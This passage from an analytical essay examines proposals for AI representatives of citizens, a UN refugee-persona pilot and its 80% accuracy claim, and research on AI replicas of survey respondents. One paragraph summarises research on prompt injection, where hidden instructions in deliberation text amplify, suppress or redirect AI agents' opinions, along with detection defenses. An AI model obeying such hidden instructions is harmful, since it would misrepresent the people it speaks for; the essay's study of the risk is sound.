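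The agents' opinions also tended to sound alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the finding suggests a kind of drift that Albrecht does not discuss: representatives could move away from their users' views before they debate each other, because the same underlying model fills in whatever the users have not told them.

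### Overseeing the chamber and ratifying its decisions

A chamber of AI representatives would itself need oversight. When Karetny asked what would stop a hidden programmer from tweaking people's digital representatives, Albrecht called regulation the first line of defense and mentioned transparency, audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These are largely the methods he considers insufficient for political machines. If auditors can prevent tampering with millions of digital citizens, they may also be able to oversee a few hundred government systems, which would weaken the case for the chamber. Otherwise, whoever controls the chamber's software could manipulate it.

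Outsiders could interfere too. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI system in ordinary text. In a deliberation, these instructions can amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the consensus. Digital citizens would have to read one another's arguments, so one malicious participant could try to influence millions of them. Gudiño-Rosero also investigates defenses, including software that detects these attacks.

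Getting people's consent is also difficult. If they have to ratify the chamber's decisions, the process is again limited by how fast people can review them. A citizen who spent half an hour on each system in Canada's federal register would need at least 200 hours, or five full working weeks, to get through it once. Without ratification, the chamber risks treating a prediction of people's views as their agreement, which Albrecht calls tyrannical.

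A compromise between the two could work like an election. Voters choose representatives for a fixed term and can remove them, but do not approve each law. Citizens could give their digital citizens a mandate that expired after a year, and vote in person on the few most serious questions. This would preserve some consent and much of the speed. However, elected politicians have rivals and journalists who publicize their mistakes, whereas if a digital citizen misread its owner's views, the owner might be the only person watching. Albrecht would need to show that people would watch more closely than Habermolt's users did.

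### Crews's objections

Alexis Crews, a senior fellow at the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, told Albrecht at the Carnegie Council that she was "not quite sold" and asked how AI representatives would serve communities that do not speak one of the 50 or so languages the models are trained on. Albrecht replied that experiments with AI deliberation had helped include people who do not speak the majority language, because the software translates quickly. He gave the example of Spanish speakers shut out of a discussion in English.

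Translation is an advantage, but Spanish is one of the languages that AI handles best. The example does not show that translation would help people whose languages barely appear in the training data, the group Crews had asked about. Crews mentioned one possible remedy, a Mozilla Foundation project to collect data on almost-forgotten languages.

Crews also doubted that citizens would want the government to use their data in this way, and asked whether they would opt in to a separate platform. Albrecht said governments already have too much data, and that his proposal would let individuals see that data and influence how governments used it, without giving governments more.

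This does not quite answer the question of consent, because a person who gave information to a tax office has not agreed to let anyone build a political representative from it. The claim about quantity is also doubtful, because Maria's instructions to her digital citizen would be a new and unusually frank record of her political values. If the government ran the platform, it would have information that it previously had to guess. Keeping the records from the government would avoid this, but some other organization would then have to hold them.

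### Hidalgo's augmented democracy

Before Albrecht proposed an AI representative for every citizen, César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, presented a similar idea in a 2018 TED talk. On his website, *Augmented Democracy*, he describes it as using digital twins, or software agents, to let people participate directly in many democratic decisions.

Hidalgo starts from a different problem, which is that parties offer voters bundles of policies. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) explain this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. Someone who likes one party's energy policy and another's health policy has to choose between the bundles. Voting separately on everything would take people too much effort, but a personal agent could handle much of this voting for them. This argument would apply even if the government used no AI, and it covers far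 more than Albrecht's single subject.

The two proposals also differ in their safeguards. Albrecht wants a public institution to connect people with their representatives. Gudiño and colleagues rely more on competition, because people who can switch between suppliers of AI are harder to manipulate. They admit that companies, investors and governments support models and could capture them. They warn that AI may represent some groups badly, such as remote indigenous communities who are offline and contribute little training data.

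In 2024 they concluded that language models were not ready for a full augmented democracy. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, are long out of date, but even with better models, it remains an open question who owns the software and whose data is missing from it. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis of October 2026 still offers building blocks for such a system rather than a complete architecture.

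### Deliberation without people

Fournier-Tombs raises a more basic objection in Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024). The essay distinguishes between AI that helps people deliberate, AI that takes part alongside them and AI that replaces them. Fournier-Tombs argues that if only digital twins deliberate, people could lose some of their agency in shaping society, along with the benefits of dialogue for the social fabric.

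The disagreement is about what deliberation is for. If its purpose is to find the policy that best fits people's existing preferences, accurate digital citizens might do it well. But many democratic theorists also value deliberation because people change their minds when they have to explain themselves to others. If Maria talked with an investigator, she might drop her objection to the fraud model, or the investigator might drop the model. If their digital citizens have that conversation for them, neither person learns anything, and an agent that changed its position would no longer represent the view its owner gave it.

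Albrecht's reply depends on the free time he expects automation to create. His book takes up Fabian Hijlkema's idea that AI could handle the "act" of politics while humans concentrate on its "art". But Fournier-Tombs points out that informal political conversation often has no clear way to influence policy. Albrecht's division of labor would need to provide one, so that a person who changed their mind over dinner could change their digital citizen's instructions before the chamber decided.

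## Tests of AI stand-ins for citizens

The Third House would work only if AI could represent people accurately. Albrecht's own evidence that AI can do this comes from a small pilot at the United Nations University (UNU). In the working paper *Does the United Nations need agents?* (May 2025), he describes two personas, AI characters that answer as a typical member of a group would.

Ask Amina simulates a middle-aged Sudanese woman in the Metche refugee camp in eastern Chad. Ask Abdalla simulates a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group from which many of the camp's residents fled. Neither copies a real individual. Albrecht wanted aid workers to be able to question Amina about refugees' needs, for instance when the workers had little time to make a case to distant donors. Negotiators could practice on Abdalla.

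Unlike a digital citizen, Amina receives no instructions from any refugee. The pilot therefore tested whether AI can guess what a group of people would say. It did not test the harder task of following one person's wishes.

### How Ask Amina worked

Users talk to a video avatar made with HeyGen, a commercial service that relies on OpenAI's language models. The avatar draws on several dozen surveys, reports and articles about refugees in the region, and a similar number of cultural items such as folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, so when someone asks a question, it searches these documents for relevant passages and passes them to the language model, which writes a reply in Amina's voice.

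Albrecht's main addition is the "anthropologist agent", software that chooses and organizes the documents. He argues that language models contain too little information about groups who rarely appear in their training data, and that retrieval helps only if someone has gathered the right material. Ideally the agent would research the existing literature, collect what a community produces about itself, interpret it under a set of ethical rules and keep it up to date. Albrecht says the pilot fell far short of this.

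The agent's "fieldwork" is collecting digital material, which is a serious limitation in Darfur, where combatants have destroyed telecommunications equipment. Albrecht suggests using material from nearby towns and the diaspora instead. But a Sudanese shopkeeper posting from abroad may have different worries from a woman waiting for rations in Metche.

The pilot also had no control in which the language model answered the same questions without the documents, so the results cannot show whether Albrecht's anthropologist agent gave better answers than an ordinary chatbot told to play a refugee.

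### The 80% score

Albrecht asked Amina 20 questions drawn from four surveys that were not in its document base. He marked an answer correct if it matched the most common answer among real respondents. Amina got 16 right, or 80%. The paper's appendix prints every question and reply, so anyone can check the marking.

| Source of the questions | Date | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition survey in Chad | November 2021 | 4 | 2 |
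| Survey on food assistance in Chad's camps | February 2021 | 3 | 2 |
| Norwegian Refugee Council news page | January 2025 | 8 | 8 |
| UN refugee agency survey of new arrivals | October 2024 | 5 | 4 |

With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. Even that range is too narrow, because some of the questions test the same fact. Two ask whether most of the refugees are women and children, two rely on the same figure for children without schooling, and three concern dependence on food aid. Counting each of these facts once leaves 12 correct answers out of 16, or 75%.

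The bigger problem is that the questions were easy to get right by agreeing. Twelve of them could be answered yes or no, and most real respondents answered no to only two, on whether women had received an education and whether children had attended school in Sudan in 2023. Someone who said "yes" every time would therefore have got ten right. Amina got eight right, saying yes ten times and giving no clear answer twice. Amina never said no, and so got both of the questions that most people answered "no" wrong.

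Amina gave two unclear answers. It said it had no diagnosis when asked about anemia, and no records when asked about a measles vaccination. Real refugees might well say the same, since nutrition surveys normally detect anemia with a blood test. Without these two questions, Amina and the person who always says yes would tie at eight out of ten.

Amina got the other eight questions right, although the marking was generous. When Albrecht asked which of four dangers it had faced on the journey to Chad, Amina named three. He counted this as correct because they included physical assault, the most common answer.

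Some replies also look more like recall than prediction. Amina said that "nearly 90 per cent" of the refugees were women and children. The same figure appears on the Norwegian Refugee Council's page, and a refugee would be unlikely to quote it about her neighbors. It could have come from another report in the document base or from the language model's training data. Albrecht's paper acknowledges that nobody outside the company can know what the training data contains. But his blog post from the following month, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), says that the questions were not in Amina's training data.

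Seven of the questions compare Amina with the wrong people, because they come from 2021 surveys, done before Sudan's current war began in April 2023. Amina told a reporter that it had fled in June 2023 (404 Media, *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*). Three of its four errors were on questions from these older surveys, so the mismatch may have made Amina look less accurate than it was.

None of the questions required Amina to choose between policies, which is the most important gap for the Third House. The closest was about the biggest challenge for children in the camp. Albrecht marked "lack of access to education" as correct because 83% of children had no access to school. That figure does not show that parents would put schooling ahead of food or medical care, which is the sort of choice an aid agency has to make.

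Scoring a persona against the most common answer also leaves out everyone who gave a different one. In the food assistance survey, Amina's "yes" earned full marks because 58% of respondents had borrowed money, but it was wrong for the other 42%. Physical assault was the "correct" answer to another question, though only 36% of new arrivals reported it. A better test would create many personas and compare the spread of their answers with that of the real respondents.

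Albrecht calls the pilot preliminary and warns that Amina may answer the same question differently if asked again. He recommends larger samples and stronger measures of accuracy. But he says in his summary that personas can accurately represent real people's voices. The appendix supports a narrower claim, that Amina can repeat widely reported facts about life in the camps.

### Agreement between Amina and Abdalla

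Albrecht read through a practice negotiation with Abdalla but did not score its performance. In the exchange, a human negotiator asked for safe passage for aid convoys to the city of El Fasher. Abdalla called military escorts "essential", but in its next reply it welcomed a monitoring scheme without military involvement. It later proposed joint inspection teams of RSF personnel and neutral observers.

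Albrecht saw in the replies a mixture of resistance and conditional cooperation that he considers typical of armed groups. He did not compare them with records of real negotiations, and a chatbot trained to be helpful would be expected to give similar replies. A mediator who had practiced on such an accommodating opponent might enter real talks overconfident. Albrecht warns that a badly modeled opponent could teach negotiators the wrong approach.

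He then had the two personas talk to each other. When asked what would make life better for people in the region, Amina listed food, clean water, healthcare, education and safe spaces for women. Abdalla called this view "very important" and endorsed nearly all of it. Amina welcomed this but said Abdalla should act on it, and Abdalla accepted that this was a commander's responsibility. In the fifth and last turn, Amina asked Abdalla to acknowledge the effect of its actions on innocent people.

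Albrecht was surprised by how much the personas agreed and thought their conversation had identified possible common ground. But most of Metche's residents are Masalit, an ethnic group that Human Rights Watch says the RSF and its allies drove out of West Darfur in a campaign of ethnic cleansing. Neither persona mentioned this. They also didn't discuss land, punishment or who would be allowed to return, which a real refugee and commander could hardly avoid.

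The agreement probably reflects the software more than Sudanese politics. The same service ran both personas, and companies train language models to be polite and constructive. Albrecht also asked each persona only to comment on what the other had said, so neither had to give anything up. In a Third House, this kind of agreement could be mistaken for a compromise. It resembles the drift that Albrecht lists among the dangers of his proposal, except that Abdalla seems very unlike a real militia commander from its first reply. A more useful trial would give agents conflicting instructions from real people and then ask those people whether they could accept the result.

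### The workshop

Albrecht presented the personas at a UNU workshop in May 2025 to humanitarian workers, mediators and development experts. UNU's *AI agents in humanitarian action* lists speakers from UN bodies, the US Army War College and Meta, and notes that taking part did not mean endorsing the technology. According to 404 Media, many reactions were negative.

Albrecht reports in his blog post that the main objection was that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones could tell their own stories. Others feared that the personas would reinforce aid workers' biases or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". Participants also saw some promise in using personas to help staff notice their own assumptions before meeting a community.

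Albrecht told 404 Media that he was "just playing around with the concept" and was not proposing the personas as a solution for the UN. He described them as a kind of straw man that people could attack to expose weaknesses. In the blog post he says that personas should complement people rather than replace them, and that spending on governance should match spending on the tools.

His working paper is less consistent. It calls personas an enhancement to surveys in one place, and in another says they could replace older methods where the risk is high. Albrecht argues that a simulated survey may be better than no data during an epidemic or a war. This is reasonable if aid workers treat the answers as guesses to check later. However, nobody can find out whether the persona is right in a place too dangerous to survey, and an agency that knows it lacks information may act more carefully than one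 relying on false information.

Albrecht's strongest safeguard is to give communities power over the personas that represent them. He wants refugee-led organizations from Darfur to review Amina, with the right to approve, change or reject it, and says they would need training and money to do this properly. The paper recommends this for the future and does not describe any such organization approving Amina before the public could talk to it.

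Community approval would address some of the workshop's complaints, but refugee leaders might approve a persona that expresses their own views and leaves out those of poorer or younger residents. The system also writes a new answer each time, so the leaders could not know everything it would say in their name when they approved it.

In *AI Agents in Global Governance* (2025), an essay for Columbia University, Albrecht also proposes letting people opt out. This is difficult with a composite like Amina, because the character combines many refugees' data and removing one person's would barely change it. The best reason for keeping personas in a supporting role, also from the essay, is that participation is a right in itself and builds trust. Albrecht argues that people who believe AI has replaced them may therefore stop trusting the institution, even if the AI describes their needs correctly.

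### Dublr's synthetic samples

Albrecht now has a commercial interest in the technology. He is chief executive of Dublr, which he described to the Ralph Bunche Institute as an attempt to build the first version of the Third House's infrastructure. The company creates synthetic samples of populations from academic research, demographic data and polls. It offers these to local and state governments, humanitarian organizations, nonprofits and community organizers. A city could, for example, use a synthetic sample of its residents to gauge reaction to a planned bus route before holding a public meeting.

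Dublr is also developing links to representatives of the communities its samples portray. At the Carnegie Council, Albrecht said that citizens should help calibrate the samples and be able to "own" the samples' output. He has not explained how communities would choose their representatives, or whether a representative could stop a government from using a sample.

This matters because the customer is the government or charity that pays for the sample, not the people it describes. A client in a hurry has little reason to pay for a slow consultation that might contradict the product. Albrecht told the Ralph Bunche Institute that cutting out human respondents is "problematic", and that a synthetic sample will never match a population exactly because people keep having new ideas. He also said Dublr has a "validation methodology", but he did not describe it, give an accuracy figure or point to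 a published test.

Dublr's product also differs from the Third House, whose digital citizens would be "personal emissaries", according to The Living Library's description of Albrecht's book. A synthetic sample represents a group, and its members need not correspond to real people.

Suppose 60 out of 100 residents support a policy, and a synthetic sample of 100 also has 60 supporters. The sample matches the residents' overall level of support exactly, but if each resident were paired with a synthetic respondent at random, only about 52 of the 100 pairs would agree. Maria, the housing benefit claimant, could correct a digital citizen that misrepresented her views. No respondent in a synthetic sample stands for her individually, so she would have to persuade a community representative that the whole sample was wrong.

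Samples are easier to build than millions of personal agents, and they need much less private information about each person. They may be a sensible product for a government that wants a rough idea of public opinion. But they lack the individual control that made the Third House resemble direct democracy, and they make Dublr more like a polling company.

### How well AI replicas predict people

Some of the research on individual replicas is more encouraging than Albrecht's pilot. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to AI agents. The agents matched the participants' answers to a long-running social survey about 69% of the time. The participants matched their own answers about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the agents reproduced the original answers about 85% as accurately as the participants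 did.

In a paper on augmented democracy, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested whether language models could predict people's policy choices, using proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained the models on some of each participant's choices and had them predict the rest. The models did better than a simple rule that assumes everyone supports whatever their preferred candidate proposes. Predicting these choices is much closer to the work of a digital citizen than answering questions about food aid, as Amina did.

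In 2025, Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues reported less favorable results from a larger test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built AI twins of members of an American survey panel from the members' detailed answers to earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins and compared 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

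These results conflict less than they appear to. If nine people in ten give the same answer, replicas can average 90% accuracy by always giving that answer, without capturing how the tenth person differs. Correlation measures whether they capture these differences. Peng and colleagues also tested the twins on new experiments, whereas Park's agents answered a standard social survey. A Third House would constantly face new questions because it would examine government systems that nobody had voted on before.

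Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's did, and that the twins were more accurate for participants who were better educated, richer and politically moderate. Albrecht's working paper cites an earlier warning from Julien Boelaert and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models gave answers that varied too little and matched particular social groups poorly. If personal agents had the same weakness, a chamber of digital citizens would be least accurate for many of the people most likely to depend on a welfare office's decisions. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) report that when models imitate human reasoning, population-level consensus often erases individual differences.

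Predicting a group's answers is a separate task, and it is the one that matters for Dublr. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 datasets to test how closely language models could reproduce the spread of answers in a group. The best model scored about 41 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely. An earlier draft (2025) reports that larger models did steadily better, so today's models would probably score higher.

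The draft also found that models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, did better on questions where people mostly agreed, while models without that training did better where opinion was divided. Amina's questions mostly had lopsided answers, which suited a chatbot. The questions that reach a legislature tend to divide people, and a synthetic sample that overstated agreement on them would mislead the government that bought it.

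The way researchers collect a model's answers also affects the result. SODA Lab's *Paper Alert* (2026) reports that Georg Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods for getting language models to answer multiple-choice surveys. They generated 32 million responses across ten models and found that the choice of method significantly changed how well the answers matched real people's. A company selling synthetic samples would therefore need to publish its method along with its accuracy, because another method could produce different results for the same population.

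Most of this research concerns people in rich countries, about whom there is plenty of data. SimulacraBench, a competition at NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, is a better test of stand-ins for people like the refugees in Metche. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues explain in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?* that it uses unreleased answers from four UN survey programs, covering tens of thousands of people in 15 countries. Teams submit their code without seeing the answers, and the organizers run it on secure computers and return only a score. A model therefore cannot do well by repeating a published figure, as Amina may have done.

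SimulacraBench also rewards models whose stated confidence matches their accuracy. Answers that a model gives a 70% chance of being right should be right about 70% of the time. MacLennan and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong model turns a bad guess into an official-looking number and could send help to the wrong place. A digital citizen with this ability could vote when its confidence in its owner's view was fairly high and otherwise ask the owner.
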